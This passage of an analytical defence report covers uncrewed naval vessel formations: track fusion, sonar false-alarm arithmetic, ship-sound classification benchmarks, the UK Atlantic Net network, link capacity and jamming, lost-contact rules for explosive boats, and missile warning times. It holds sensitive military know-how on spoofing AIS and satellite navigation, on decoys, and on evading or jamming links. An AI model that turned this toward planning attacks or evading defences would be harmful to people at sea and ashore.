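The last column assumes that errors are equally large in every direction and follow a bell curve. By the tenth repetition, the target will usually be outside the circle that an operator sends a boat to search.

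If every track carried a record of the observations behind it, the software could subtract the information two tracks shared. Suppose each track has an error of 100 metres and half of its information comes from the same scout. Together, the two tracks contain one and a half times as much information as one, so the combined error is 100/√1.5, or about 82 metres. This bookkeeping becomes complicated when vessels pass tracks around in circles.

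Covariance intersection is a remedy for cases where nobody knows how much two tracks have in common. Instead of adding the information from both, it takes a weighted average:

1/σ² = w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂²

The software chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that gives the smallest error. If both errors are 100 metres, the result is 100 metres for any weight, so repeating a report does not make it look more certain. *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains that the method never overstates certainty, however much the two tracks have in common, provided that neither track overstated its own certainty.

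The method can still improve accuracy greatly when the tracks have different weaknesses. Suppose two scouts detect a boat from directions at right angles to each other, and each radar is accurate to 20 metres in range but only 200 metres sideways. Covariance intersection gives an error of about 28 metres in both directions. If the software could treat the tracks as independent, the error could fall to 20 metres.

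*Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) tested this in a simulation that gradually increased the error two tracks had in common. Fusion that assumed independence became increasingly overconfident, while covariance intersection did not. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) includes covariance intersection in a design for a team of drones that track objects at sea and share their position estimates.

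Covariance intersection is too cautious when the estimates are independent. Combining two independent 100-metre estimates this way still gives an uncertainty of 100 metres instead of 71, which doubles the area a boat has to search. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes this gap to not knowing the correlation, and therefore treats it as a reason to measure the correlation. For a formation of 20 vessels under one navy's control, it seems sensible to label each track with the sensors that contributed to it and use covariance intersection only when the labels are missing.

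A navy can also test whether its display shows uncertainty accurately by tracking a friendly boat whose position is known. If the boat lies outside its 95% circle a quarter of the time, the software is probably counting some data twice or underestimating a sensor's error. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends running such checks continuously.

### Twenty-five alarms for one submarine

Sonar produces many false contacts from whales, wrecks, rocks and distant ships. If all 20 vessels in the formation carried sonar and each produced one false submarine contact an hour, there would be 480 a day. Suppose one real submarine also produces one contact, and a classifier correctly identifies 95% of real contacts and 95% of false ones.

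The classifier wrongly labels 5% of the 480 false contacts as submarines, which produces 24 false alarms a day. It has a 95% chance of recognising the real submarine. Operators therefore get about 25 alarms a day on average, and only about one of them (4%) is real. Most alarms are false, even with a good classifier, because false contacts outnumber the submarine by 480 to one.

If only four vessels had sonar, as in the imaginary formation, there would be 96 false contacts and about six alarms a day, and 17% of the alarms would be real. But four vessels would also search much less water.

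Sending a second vessel to check each alarm would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first vessel's. A second classifier with the same accuracy would cut the 24 false alarms to about one, and the two together would still recognise the submarine 90% of the time, so 43% of the remaining alarms would be real. However, if one sonar classifier mistakes a wreck for a submarine, another may make the same mistake, especially if both vessels run the same software. An active sonar or an aircraft with a different kind of sensor would be a better check.

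Twenty-five alarms a day is about one an hour, so the operators have time to look at each one. Responding to them is harder if every alarm requires a helicopter or another vessel to leave its station. The navy could set the classifier to raise fewer alarms, but the classifier would then miss more submarines. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of false contacts but missed one submarine in five, it would raise between five and six alarms a day.

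### How well software recognises ships by sound

The 95% in this example is much higher than recent public results. For *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) collected 2,460 hours of sound from 4,218 vessels off western Canada. They trained software to sort five-second clips into cargo ships, tankers, tugs, passenger ships and background noise. Their best model was right 66.5% of the time on vessels not in its training data.

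Many earlier scores were higher because researchers had split recordings at random, so clips of the same ship ended up in both the training and the test data. The software could then score well by memorising individual ships. Hashemi and colleagues measured the effect with one of their models on three collections of recordings:

| Collection | Accuracy with a random split | Accuracy with vessels kept apart |
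|---|---|---|
| DeepShip, four ship types | 71% | 59% |
| VTUAD, four ship types and background noise | 89% | 42% |
| UniqueShip, four ship types and background noise | 83% | 67% |

A naval buyer should ask how a supplier split its data into training and test sets before trusting an accuracy figure, because an enemy submarine is very likely to be a vessel whose sound was not in the training data.

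Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) had a similar experience in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*. Their small model was 99% accurate on one widely used set of clips, but they could not confirm that the training and test clips came from different recordings. On DeepShip, where they could keep training and test recordings separate, the model's best F1 score, which penalizes both missed ships and false labels, was 0.72 out of 1. They also tried to reproduce a published accuracy of 95% and got 62%, although the original work left out some details they needed.

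A model 71 times larger did no better on new recordings, a useful result for UUVs with little power to spare. More varied data may help more. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships in the training data raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by only about one point.

*ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents the largest of these collections, at 4,521 hours. Adding some of its recordings to the training data raised the best accuracy on DeepShip from 68.1% to 69.4%, a smaller change than the variation between repeated runs. In a separate test, software correctly identified the ship in a clip from a list of 50 ships 53% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing. That could help an operator recognise a vessel that a sensor lost a few hours ago, if the vessel is already on the list.

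None of these scores measures how well software can find a submarine. The labels come from AIS signals, which submerged submarines do not transmit, and the labelled ships were within two kilometres of the microphone. Military vessels account for less than 11 of the 3,107 labelled hours in ONCship. Navies have secret recordings of submarines, so their classifiers may be much better, but outsiders have no scores to check.

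### The network planned for Atlantic Bastion

Atlantic Bastion is Britain's plan to find Russian submarines in the North Atlantic using crewed ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels. The Royal Navy (2025) says the plan will connect them through "AI-powered acoustic detection technology" and a "digital targeting web". According to the UK Defence Journal, new Type 26 frigates will act as command nodes, and software will fuse the data into a "digitally networked picture".

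The plan's first phase, Atlantic Net, is a network of sensors. Barton's *Special Report* for the defence publisher Janes describes how companies demonstrated equipment for it over four months from January 2026. The equipment included seabed microphones, USVs with towed sonar, drones that drop listening buoys, underwater gliders and remote control centres. The Royal Navy (2026) called the demonstrations successful, but its account gives no detection ranges, false alarm rates or classification scores, and doesn't mention any test in which all this equipment fed data into a single picture. The trials show that a navy can buy the parts, but fusing their data is harder.

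In November 2026 the UK government announced a framework agreement with Ocean Infinity Solutions that makes possible an initial £90 million investment. The Ministry of Defence's *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* (2026) says the agreement will combine underwater sensing, communications, remote operations and data services in one system under the Royal Navy's direction. Naval News' *UK Royal Navy Details Multi-layered, All-Domain Approach to Building North Atlantic Deterrence* reports that the contractor owns and operates the equipment under the navy's oversight.

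Allison (2026), in *UK Atlantic Net sub-hunting network to go live within months*, reports that General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the Royal Navy, said Atlantic Net would be operational "within months". Forces News' *Atlantic Net* gives September 2027 as the date for the minimum capability and says the network will cover three times the initial area by February 2028. Later phases of Atlantic Bastion would add navy-owned vessels, including the Type 92 and Type 93.

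Forces News describes the network as a tripwire that alerts warships and aircraft, so each false alarm could send a frigate or patrol aircraft to empty sea. If covering three times the area takes three times as many sensors, the network will produce about three times as many false contacts, even though the number of Russian submarines will not triple. If the contractor's staff send only finished tracks, the navy will depend on their judgement of which sounds to discard, and a frigate that combines those tracks with its own will need to know which sensors they came from. The public announcements do not address these issues.

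### Decoys and false positions

An enemy can hide from sensors, create false contacts or disguise real ones. A metal reflector on a cheap float can look like a boat on radar, a submarine can release a decoy that imitates its sound, and an explosive boat can look like a fishing boat to a camera. Each trick works mainly against one type of sensor, so combining sensors is a good defence. A float that returns a strong radar echo but looks like a barrel on camera is probably a decoy.

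Decoys still partly work even if the operators identify all of them correctly, because checking them takes up scouts' time. If an enemy releases 20 floats and a scout needs three minutes to get close enough to inspect each one, checking them all takes an hour of scouts' time.

AIS is easy to abuse because a ship's crew can switch it off, and anyone with suitable radio equipment can broadcast a false name or position. A false position several miles from any radar contact is easy to catch, but one closer to the ship's true position can do more damage. Suppose software tracks a distant vessel using radar with an expected error of 200 metres and AIS with an assumed error of ten metres. If the crew broadcasts a position 500 metres from the true one, the mismatch is about 2.5 times the expected error, so the software accepts the report if its gate is set at 3 times. Because the software weights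 each source by its precision, it gives the AIS position more than 99% of the weight and moves the track by almost the full 500 metres.

That weighting is sensible for avoiding collisions with ships that broadcast accurate AIS data. In combat, software should give AIS a much larger expected error or use it only as a claim about identity. Covariance intersection doesn't help here, because it assumes that each source's stated error is accurate.

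An enemy can also broadcast false satellite navigation signals that make an unmanned vessel miscalculate its position. If the signals shift one scout's calculated position by a kilometre, every contact it reports shifts too, and comparing its tracks with its neighbours' should expose the error. If they shift all 12 scouts' positions by a kilometre in the same direction, the tracks will agree but all be wrong. Averaging across the 12 scouts would cut independent errors of 100 metres to about 29 metres, but would leave the shared one-kilometre shift unchanged. The control ship therefore needs a separate reference, such as its own radar measurements of the scouts' positions or a known point on the coast.

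### Does fusion reduce an operator's work?

Fusion reduces the number of contacts. In the imaginary attack, correctly merging the 20 contacts into eight vessels would give the operators 45 seconds for each instead of 18. With the software, they also don't have to compare radar contacts with AIS positions by hand, which is slow and dull.

A combined display may hide the doubts an operator most needs to know about. If the software merges two attackers travelling 100 metres apart, the display shows one boat and nobody looks for the other. If the camera evidence slightly favours "fishing boat" over "attack boat", a plain fishing boat symbol hides how close the decision was. Software that requires sensors to agree could also suppress warnings about hazards that only one sensor can detect. In Osga and colleagues' experiment, sailors missed half the collision hazards that were visible only on camera.

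Fusion can also spread one sensor's error to every console. If a scout's compass is faulty, its misplaced contacts can shift accurate tracks or create duplicates for everyone, including the officers who control the weapons, rather than misleading only the operator who supervises that scout. However, software that compares scouts can detect that all of one scout's contacts are off by three degrees, which its operator would probably miss.

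On balance, a formation of 20 vessels needs fusion, because three people cannot compare that many sensors by hand during an attack. The number of contacts removed is a poor measure of fusion on its own, so a navy should also count how often the software merges two vessels, splits one into two or mislabels one, and how long operators take to discover the mistake. Operators may save less time than the drop in contacts implies if they have to open each track to check its source.

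Displays can show much of the uncertainty without adding many symbols. An ellipse around a track can show where the vessel might be. The ellipse would be long and thin for a contact from one sonar, and small and round for a boat that two radars have detected. It should grow when detections stop, since a boat travelling at 30 knots could be 930 metres away after a minute. If multiple hypothesis tracking has not resolved whether there are one or two boats, the symbol could show "1 or 2".

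The number of independent sources is also more useful than the number of reports. With a label such as "three reports, one radar", an operator is less likely to mistake repetition for confirmation. A submarine alarm in the earlier example should show the 4% chance that it is real, perhaps as "about 1 in 25", rather than the classifier's 95% accuracy. To calculate that chance, the navy has to estimate how common submarines are in the area, and that estimate may be badly wrong.

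Twenty tracks with ellipses, source lists and probabilities would clutter the display, so the software has to choose which uncertainties to show. It could show merchant ships in little detail and give full detail for any track that is close to the ship, that an officer might fire at, or that has conflicting sensor data.

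## Radio, satellite and underwater links

An operator depends entirely on a communications link to see what is around an unmanned vessel and to send it orders. Processing sensor data aboard the vessels reduces the load on that link, but an enemy can still jam it, and a captain may have to switch it off to keep the control ship hidden.

### What a link has to carry

Orders and status reports need far less of a link's capacity than pictures and sound. A new waypoint or search area fits in a 100-byte message, and so does a vessel's report of its position, fuel and engine condition.

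Suppose each of the 20 vessels in the imaginary formation is tracking ten contacts. Every ten seconds, it sends 100 bytes about each contact and another 100 about itself. That is 880 bits a second for one vessel and about 18,000 for all 20. A compressed video stream of moderate quality needs about two million bits a second, so live video from all 20 vessels needs 40 million bits a second, more than 2,000 times as much as these reports.

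| What the vessels send | Million bits a second |
|---|---|
| Tracks and status reports | 0.02 |
| The same, plus a 50-kilobyte still picture of each of 20 contacts during a two-minute attack | 0.08 |
| The same tracks and reports, plus one video stream for each of the three operators | 6 |
| Tracks, reports and live video from all 20 vessels | 40 |
| Raw sound from four towed sonars with 64 microphones each | 131 |

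Encryption and error correction would add to all of these figures. Three operators can't watch 20 cameras anyway, and a still picture may be enough to rule out a fishing boat. But an operator needs video to tell whether the people in a boat are hauling nets or preparing to attack, and in an attack several vessels may have to send video at once.

In April 2025, the US Navy tested unmanned boats and aerial drones in California using Starlink, SpaceX's network of close to 10,000 satellites in low orbit. Starlink struggled to provide a solid connection because controlling several systems took so much data. A Navy safety report concluded that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). A trial with a single boat could easily have not revealed this problem. The safety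 report also faulted radios and a network system from two other suppliers.

### How far a radio reaches

Radios that can carry video need a nearly clear line between the two antennas, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. The greatest distance is approximately

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antennas in metres. Geometry alone would give a factor of 3.57. The air bends radio waves slightly downwards, which has about the same effect as making the Earth's radius a third larger, and this raises the factor to 4.12.

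If the control ship's antenna is 25 metres above the water and the USV's is four metres, the range is 4.12 × (5 + 2), or about 29 kilometres (15.6 nautical miles). The scouts' ring is ten nautical miles out, well inside that range. But a scout that goes another six nautical miles out to inspect a contact loses its direct link just when the operator wants a picture.

An aerial drone at a height of 300 metres can relay the signal between a USV 80 kilometres away and a control ship 92 kilometres away in the opposite direction. Scouts can also relay for one another, because two four-metre antennas have a range of about nine nautical miles and neighbours in the ring are five nautical miles apart. In both arrangements, one failure can cut off several boats. These ranges are upper limits, since waves can block a small boat's antenna and a weak transmitter may not reach the horizon.

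### Satellites and the crews who use them

Satellites connect vessels beyond the reach of a relay. The best evidence that this works in combat comes from Ukraine. Its sea drones are mostly remote-controlled, Reuters reported in August 2025. Group 13, a unit of Ukrainian military intelligence, steers its Magura boats from suitcase-sized consoles with joysticks, screens and safety switches, according to The Independent. Sidharth Kaushal of the London think tank RUSI explains in its *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025) that satellite antennas let operators guide the boats and classify targets from the video.

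A live link lets a crew change its plan during a mission. Group 13 had set out for a different target on the night in February 2024 when it sank the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov. The unit's commander recalls in Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025) that the operators redirected the boats when new intelligence showed the ship heading into the middle of them. At a harbour barrier, an operator judges whether a boat can get through and, if not, detonates the first one to clear a path for the rest.

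In March 2024 the corvette Sergei Kotov tried to escape by manoeuvring between civilian vessels, but five unmanned boats immobilised and sank it. The operators presumably needed good video to keep the boats on the right ship. Still, a raid by a few boats on one warship is much easier to supervise than a screen of unmanned vessels that has to sort through dozens of unknown contacts.

The Royal Navy used even more people per boat in a 72-hour exercise off Scotland. Sailors, marines and soldiers aboard a ship in Portsmouth piloted five 7.2-metre Rattler boats from 500 miles away. The boats escorted two ships playing foreign warships. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that each boat had a pilot and a second person who ran its systems and helped with the data. At that ratio, the imaginary formation's 20 vessels would need 40 people at consoles instead of three. The boats can follow programmed routes,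 and the navy expects them to eventually work without direct human control.

For remote control, the reliability of the network matters more than distance. In 2024 the British and allied navies, working from Portugal, controlled vessels more than 10,000 miles away in Australia, according to the Royal Navy (2024). Light covers that distance in about a twentieth of a second. In August 2025 a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen US Navy USVs drifting off California for almost an hour, Marine Link reports. If they had been screening a ship moving at 15 knots, the ship would have travelled nearly 15 nautical miles before they could follow.

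A navy that rents its link also depends on the owner and the owner's government. In early 2026 SpaceX blocked the Starlink terminals that Russian forces had been using without permission. Khomenko (2026), in *Losing Starlink Broke Down Russia’s Plans for Black Sea Drone Fleet Campaign*, reports that this disrupted Russian plans to use more USVs.

On 14 October 2026, SpaceX restricted Ukrainian accounts on Starshield, its secure network for governments and militaries. Links to moving drones began to drop at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). The threshold rose to 160 kilometres an hour the next day, but service had not fully recovered by 16 October.

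*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes that claim to two US officials and a Western official. *White House behind Starshield speed limit over Ukraine* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports that a US official denied President Trump had made the request. A USV's speed of 35 knots is 65 kilometres an hour, so most boats would have stayed just below the limit. But SpaceX had given no warning, and a limit of 60 kilometres an hour would have affected them.

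### Links under water

A submerged UUV has to communicate by sound unless it trails a cable. Sound takes ten seconds to travel 15 kilometres through seawater, so an operator at that distance waits at least 20 seconds for a reply. Sound also carries very little data. At 1,000 bits a second, a plausible rate over a few kilometres, a 100-byte message takes 0.8 seconds to send and a 50-kilobyte sonar picture takes nearly seven minutes.

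Landreth and Pfau therefore expect submarine crews to control UUVs from fairly close by and to receive only occasional status updates from those farther away. A USV can relay messages between the two, using sound to communicate with the UUV and radio to communicate with the control ship. This shortens the distance covered by sound, which is the slower link, but an enemy submarine may hear the signals. A UUV can also surface to use its radio, but this interrupts its search and risks detection.

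### How delay affects steering, aiming and cancelling

Latency is the delay between an event at the vessel and its appearance on the display, or between a command and its execution. An operator who responds to what the display shows is subject to both delays. Sending a signal through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes a quarter of a second each way. A satellite a few hundred kilometres up adds only hundredths of a second, but compressing the video and waiting for space on a busy network can add much more.

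A boat making 35 knots covers 18 metres a second. With half a second of delay each way, an operator steering by camera sees the boat nine metres behind its actual position, and each correction takes effect after the boat has travelled another nine metres. The operator can easily turn the rudder, see no response and turn it too far. Supervisory control largely avoids this problem because a new waypoint is almost as useful a second later.

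Link delay makes it harder to aim a gun remotely. A target crossing at 30 knots moves nearly eight metres during a half-second delay, so an operator who aims at the on-screen image of a seven-metre boat may hit the water behind it. Software aboard the USV can keep the gun pointed at a target the operator has chosen. Heat-seeking missiles, such as those on Group 13's Magura V7, tolerate delay better because they steer themselves after launch.

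To cancel an attack, an operator has to see a reason to stop, react and get the order to the boat. If the operator takes three seconds to react, an explosive boat making 35 knots covers these distances before it can respond:

| Delay each way | Time until the order takes effect | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 63 metres |
| 1 second | 5 seconds | 90 metres |
| 5 seconds | 13 seconds | 234 metres |
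| 30 seconds | 63 seconds | 1,134 metres |

If a ferry comes into view 200 metres ahead, the operator can call off the attack in time if the delay is one second, but not if it is five. The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell experienced delays of about 30 seconds when their network faltered. A display should show the age of each picture, because an old picture can look exactly like a new one.

### Jamming, lost positions and intruders

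A jammer transmits on a link's frequencies to drown out the signal. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if a scout is 20 kilometres from its control ship and 10 kilometres from a jammer of the same power, the jamming arrives four times as strong as the control signal. An antenna that picks up little from the jammer's direction can make the control signal the stronger of the two. Radios can also change frequency rapidly, or send data more slowly so that it survives more noise. A jammed link may therefore still carry tracks and short orders after the video has failed.

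Satellite links resist jamming fairly well because the antennas point at the sky. But by mid-2026 Russia had deployed a system that could suppress Starlink over about 20 square kilometres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine's drones* (2026). Russian forces used it against aerial drones over land. If the area is a circle, it is about five kilometres across, and a boat at 30 knots would cross it in less than six minutes. One jammer could therefore protect a harbour entrance but not a large stretch of sea.

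The jammer consists of six trailers with dish antennas, and its powerful signal makes it easy to find. By July, Ukraine had identified ten of these jammers and destroyed two, one within hours of detecting it. These figures come from the Ukrainian side, which has good reason to stress the system's weaknesses.

An enemy who jams the link will probably jam satellite navigation too, since its signals are very weak when they reach the sea. A boat's software can estimate its position from speed and compass heading, but an unexpected current of one knot puts the estimate a nautical mile off after an hour. Radar can correct the error if a known coastline is in range. Losing both the link and satellite navigation is much worse than losing one, because the operator cannot correct the boat's position and the boat may not find its way back into radio range.

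A cyberattack could cut the link, and an intruder in the control system could also send false orders to the boats or false tracks to the operators. Encryption hides the messages, and a digital signature lets a boat's software reject orders from anyone without the right key. The software must also reject old orders, or an enemy could record a genuine command to return and transmit it again during a battle. Each boat should have its own keys, since an enemy who captures one may be able to extract them.

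Intruders can also get around technical protections by paying people. To get past the block on their Starlink terminals, some Russian units tried to pay Ukrainian civilians to register terminals for them, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Drone Boats Fitted with Illicit Starlink Terminals*.

### Radio silence

A ship that sends radio orders to its protective screen of unmanned vessels can reveal its own position. An enemy with two distant receivers can locate the ship by crossing their bearings on its transmissions. If the ship's antenna is 25 metres up, the radio horizon formula shows that another ship with an antenna at the same height could receive the signals at 41 kilometres, and an aircraft at 10,000 metres could receive them at more than 430 kilometres.

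A ship under radio silence can still receive. If the USVs keep transmitting, and their radios do not need a reply to every message, operators on the ship can monitor them but cannot intervene. The USVs' signals could also help an enemy find the ship, because a ring of transmitters suggests something valuable in the middle. A control centre ashore could send the USVs orders by satellite while the ship only listens, which is a good argument for having a second crew there.

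A ship that is trying to hide can compromise by keeping its transmissions short. At 100,000 bits a second, a 100-byte order takes 8 milliseconds to send. That brevity makes the signal harder to detect, as does aiming a narrow beam at a relay. The ship could send a few such orders an hour at modest risk. Remotely steering a boat by hand is a poor choice because it requires constant transmissions.

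### What a vessel does when contact is lost

Before it leaves port, a vessel needs instructions for what to do if it loses contact, including how long the link must be down before they apply. If the limit is five seconds, the vessel may abandon its task every time a wave blocks the antenna. If it is ten minutes, a vessel moving at 30 knots travels five nautical miles unsupervised before the instructions apply.

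| Instruction | Where it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Quiet water near friendly forces | The boat drifts, blocks traffic or falls into enemy hands |
| Return | Missions with a safe, agreed meeting place | The boat leaves a gap in the screen and may lead an enemy to the ship |
| Continue | Surveys and searches without weapons | The boat follows orders that no longer fit the situation |
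| Finish an approved attack | A short final run at a fixed military target | Nobody can cancel if the target moves or civilians appear |

A stopped boat is an obstacle, even if stopping seems the safest choice. In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, a software fault stalled a USV. While officials were trying to fix it, another USV hit the stalled boat's side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea the other, according to Reuters.

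Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water. He or she survived and declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. A better radio link might therefore not have prevented either accident. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software.

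A boat that loses its link has difficulty returning because the control ship moves. After an hour at 15 knots, the ship is 15 nautical miles from where it was when contact was lost, so the boat needs a meeting place that the crew chose in advance. The ship's gunners also need to know the meeting place, since a friendly boat speeding towards them without a working link looks a lot like an attacker. If a jammer affects all 12 scouts and they all return, none are left to form the screen.

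Ukraine lost contact with four explosive USVs near Sevastopol on the afternoon of 4 June 2026 and never regained it, as Marica reports in *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (2026). The next morning one exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța, 500 metres from an oil terminal. Nobody was hurt, because Ukraine had warned Romania and the authorities had evacuated the port. The other three exploded off the coast.

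The Ukrainian Navy blamed Russian electronic warfare and said the boat had drifted (Romanenko, 2026, *Ukrainian Navy issues statement on drone incident in Romania*). But the boats were about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast when they lost contact, so this one must have averaged at least six knots, which is too fast for drifting. Its engine was probably running for much of the night. It may have been following a lost-contact instruction, or false navigation signals may have misdirected it.

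A month earlier, Greek fishermen had found a Magura in a cave on the island of Lefkada with its engine running, moving in circles, according to The Maritime Executive's *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea* (2026). The cause is unclear, but both cases show why an explosive boat also needs an instruction for making itself safe. A timer that disarms the explosives protects a neutral port but leaves the boat intact for an enemy to study, while a self-destruct charge prevents that but could go off near a ferry.

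The hardest case is a boat that loses contact after an officer has approved its attack. Jamming is likely to be strongest near the target, so if boats give up whenever they lose contact, a jammer is an excellent defence. If they carry on, nobody can stop them, and whether that is lawful is a separate question. A navy could limit the approval to a certain area and time, but a ship making 30 knots moves about 460 metres in 30 seconds, so the area around a moving target soon has to be large enough to include other vessels. It is much easier to limit an attack to a stationary target, such as the submarine on a dock at Bandar Abbas.

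### Do unreliable links make autonomy unavoidable?

The US military is aiming for boats that can move in swarms without human command, partly because it expects to fight an enemy that can attack its communication links. The case for autonomous steering is convincing because outages, jamming and political decisions have all interrupted links since 2025, and a boat that cannot avoid collisions by itself becomes dangerous as soon as its link fails.

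Others argue that navies can confine missions to places where the links are reliable. Ukraine drove much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the western Black Sea with remote-controlled boats that cost about $250,000 each, while some of the more autonomous American speedboats cost a few million dollars. Clark, the Hudson Institute analyst, also thinks that Starlink's low price and wide coverage outweigh the risk of an outage, telling Reuters that "you accept those vulnerabilities".

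A backup link can reduce the time a boat is out of contact. If one link works 95% of the time, the boat is out of contact for 72 minutes a day. A second, equally reliable link would reduce that to less than four minutes, provided the two fail independently. But jamming, a damaged mast or a power failure on the boat could cut both at once.

Confining missions suits raiders better than escorts. A raiding crew can wait for another night or attack another harbour, but a screen has to follow its ship, and an enemy can start jamming when it attacks. The hypothetical formation's scouts are at least within direct radio range of the ship, so they don't need a satellite. A navy that wants a wider screen has to accept more time without contact.

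The missile vessels can steer themselves and hold fire when they lose contact, but the formation then has fewer missiles it can fire. That loss may be acceptable if the control ship has enough missiles of its own, but not if the unmanned vessels carry most of the formation's missiles.

A weak link may also carry an officer's approval to fire, which fits in 100 bytes, when it cannot carry video. The officer could then still authorise a shot, but would have to judge the target from a symbol on a chart.

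## Decision time when contacts and attacks arrive together

A missile flying just above the waves can hit a ship about a minute and a half after the ship's radar first detects it. If the missile is supersonic, the crew may have only half a minute. Even with a perfect link, an officer who has to approve each shot has very little time, and less per shot if several contacts appear at once.

### The steps of an engagement

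| Step | What has to happen | Who usually does it on a US warship |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A radar or other sensor picks up an object | Software |
| Track | Successive detections show the object's course, speed and height | Software |
| Identify | Somebody works out what the object is and whose it is | Software suggests an answer and people judge it |
| Decide | Somebody chooses whether to fire and with which weapon | The captain, or an officer acting for the captain |
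| Fire | The weapon leaves the ship | Software aims it and a person releases it |
| Assess | The crew checks whether the shot worked and fires again if it did not | Software and people |

Software can do all six steps. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects a ship at short range, searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks the result by itself, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). Navies keep people in the sequence mainly to identify and decide. Radar measures an object's position and speed but does not show who is flying it or why.

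That limit also applies to Aegis, the combat system that connects the radar, computers and missiles of US cruisers and destroyers. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement.

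### Warning times

The horizon formula for radio links also gives the distance at which a radar can first detect a missile. The table assumes that the missile flies five metres above the sea at either 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or 900 metres a second, about two and a half times the speed of sound.

| Radar and target | Distance from the target at detection | Time at 300 m/s | Time at 900 m/s |
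|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's radar at 20 metres, missile aimed at the ship | 28 km | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| USV's radar at 4 metres, missile aimed at the USV | 17 km | 58 seconds | 19 seconds |
| USV's radar 10 nautical miles out, missile passing over it towards the ship | 36 km | 120 seconds | 40 seconds |

A scout in the right place therefore gives the ship 28 more seconds against the slower missile and nine against the faster one. If the scout's track takes nine seconds to reach the ship's display, the ship gains no time against the faster missile.

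The crew can't spend all of this time deciding, because the ship's own missile needs time to reach the target. If that missile averages 900 metres a second and has to hit the attacking missile at least five kilometres from the ship, the crew must fire within 70 seconds of detecting the slower missile, or in less than 20 seconds for the faster one. If building a track and preparing the launcher take ten seconds, the crew has fewer than ten seconds to decide whether to fire at the faster missile.

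The crew has less time to decide if it wants to check the result of its first shot before firing a second. If it takes five seconds to assess whether the first shot hit and then fires again, it has to fire the first shot within 56 seconds against the slower missile. Against the faster one, it would have to fire before the radar had detected anything, so it would instead have to fire two missiles at once and accept that one may be wasted.

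A radar on an aerial drone 300 metres up could detect the same missiles at about 80 kilometres, giving four and a half minutes' warning at the lower speed and 90 seconds at the higher. *An Integrated Command and Control Architecture Concept for Unmanned Systems* (Buckley, Cunningham and colleagues, 2010) models the defence of a valuable ship in 2030 and concludes that stopping high-speed missiles would require autonomous aircraft. It estimates a fleet of 35, each able to detect a missile at 20 kilometres. The paper was a student design project at the Naval Postgraduate School, so the fleet size is only a rough guide. But the warning times support its main conclusion, since a ship's own radar is too low to give people much time to respond.

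### Six contacts at once

Extra operators help only if there is enough time for at least one assessment. Suppose six contacts appear at once, each takes 30 seconds to assess, and the deadline is 92 seconds. One operator could assess three of them, and two operators could assess all six. With a 31-second deadline, three operators could assess only three contacts between them, and with a 19-second deadline nobody could finish assessing any.

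The order in which the operator assesses contacts also matters. If two of the six contacts are missiles and the operator takes them in random order, the first three will include both missiles only one time in five. The operator might do better to glance at each contact for five seconds first. That takes 30 seconds and leaves time for two full assessments, which is enough if the glances correctly identified the two missiles. Software can rank contacts faster, for example by how soon each would reach the ship, but an enemy who knows how it ranks them can send fast decoys ahead of the real attack.

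When contacts arrive steadily instead of all at once, the basic queue model gives the share still undecided after a time t:

share undecided = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

Here μ is the number of contacts an operator can assess per minute and λ is the number that arrive per minute. With μ = 2 and λ = 1.4, which is 70% utilisation, 55% of contacts are still undecided one minute after they arrive. The next table applies the formula to the warning times. Its last column is for an operator with no other contacts, so the only delay is the assessment itself.

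| Time available | Undecided at 70% utilisation | Undecided with no other contacts |
|---|---|---|
| 92 seconds | 40% | 5% |
| 58 seconds | 56% | 14% |
| 31 seconds | 73% | 36% |
| 19 seconds | 83% | 53% |

A 70% ceiling on utilisation is far too high for missile defence. This operator could decide 95% of contacts within 92 seconds only if they arrived no more than about once every 22 minutes. A navy would have to keep operators almost idle so that they were free when a missile appeared, and they would then find it hard to stay alert through long, quiet watches.

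The Aegis radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). One person assessing two targets a minute would need 50 minutes to assess 100. Software therefore has to dismiss most of them before anyone looks, and people can check only the few it marks as dangerous or doubtful.

### Submarine hunting is slower

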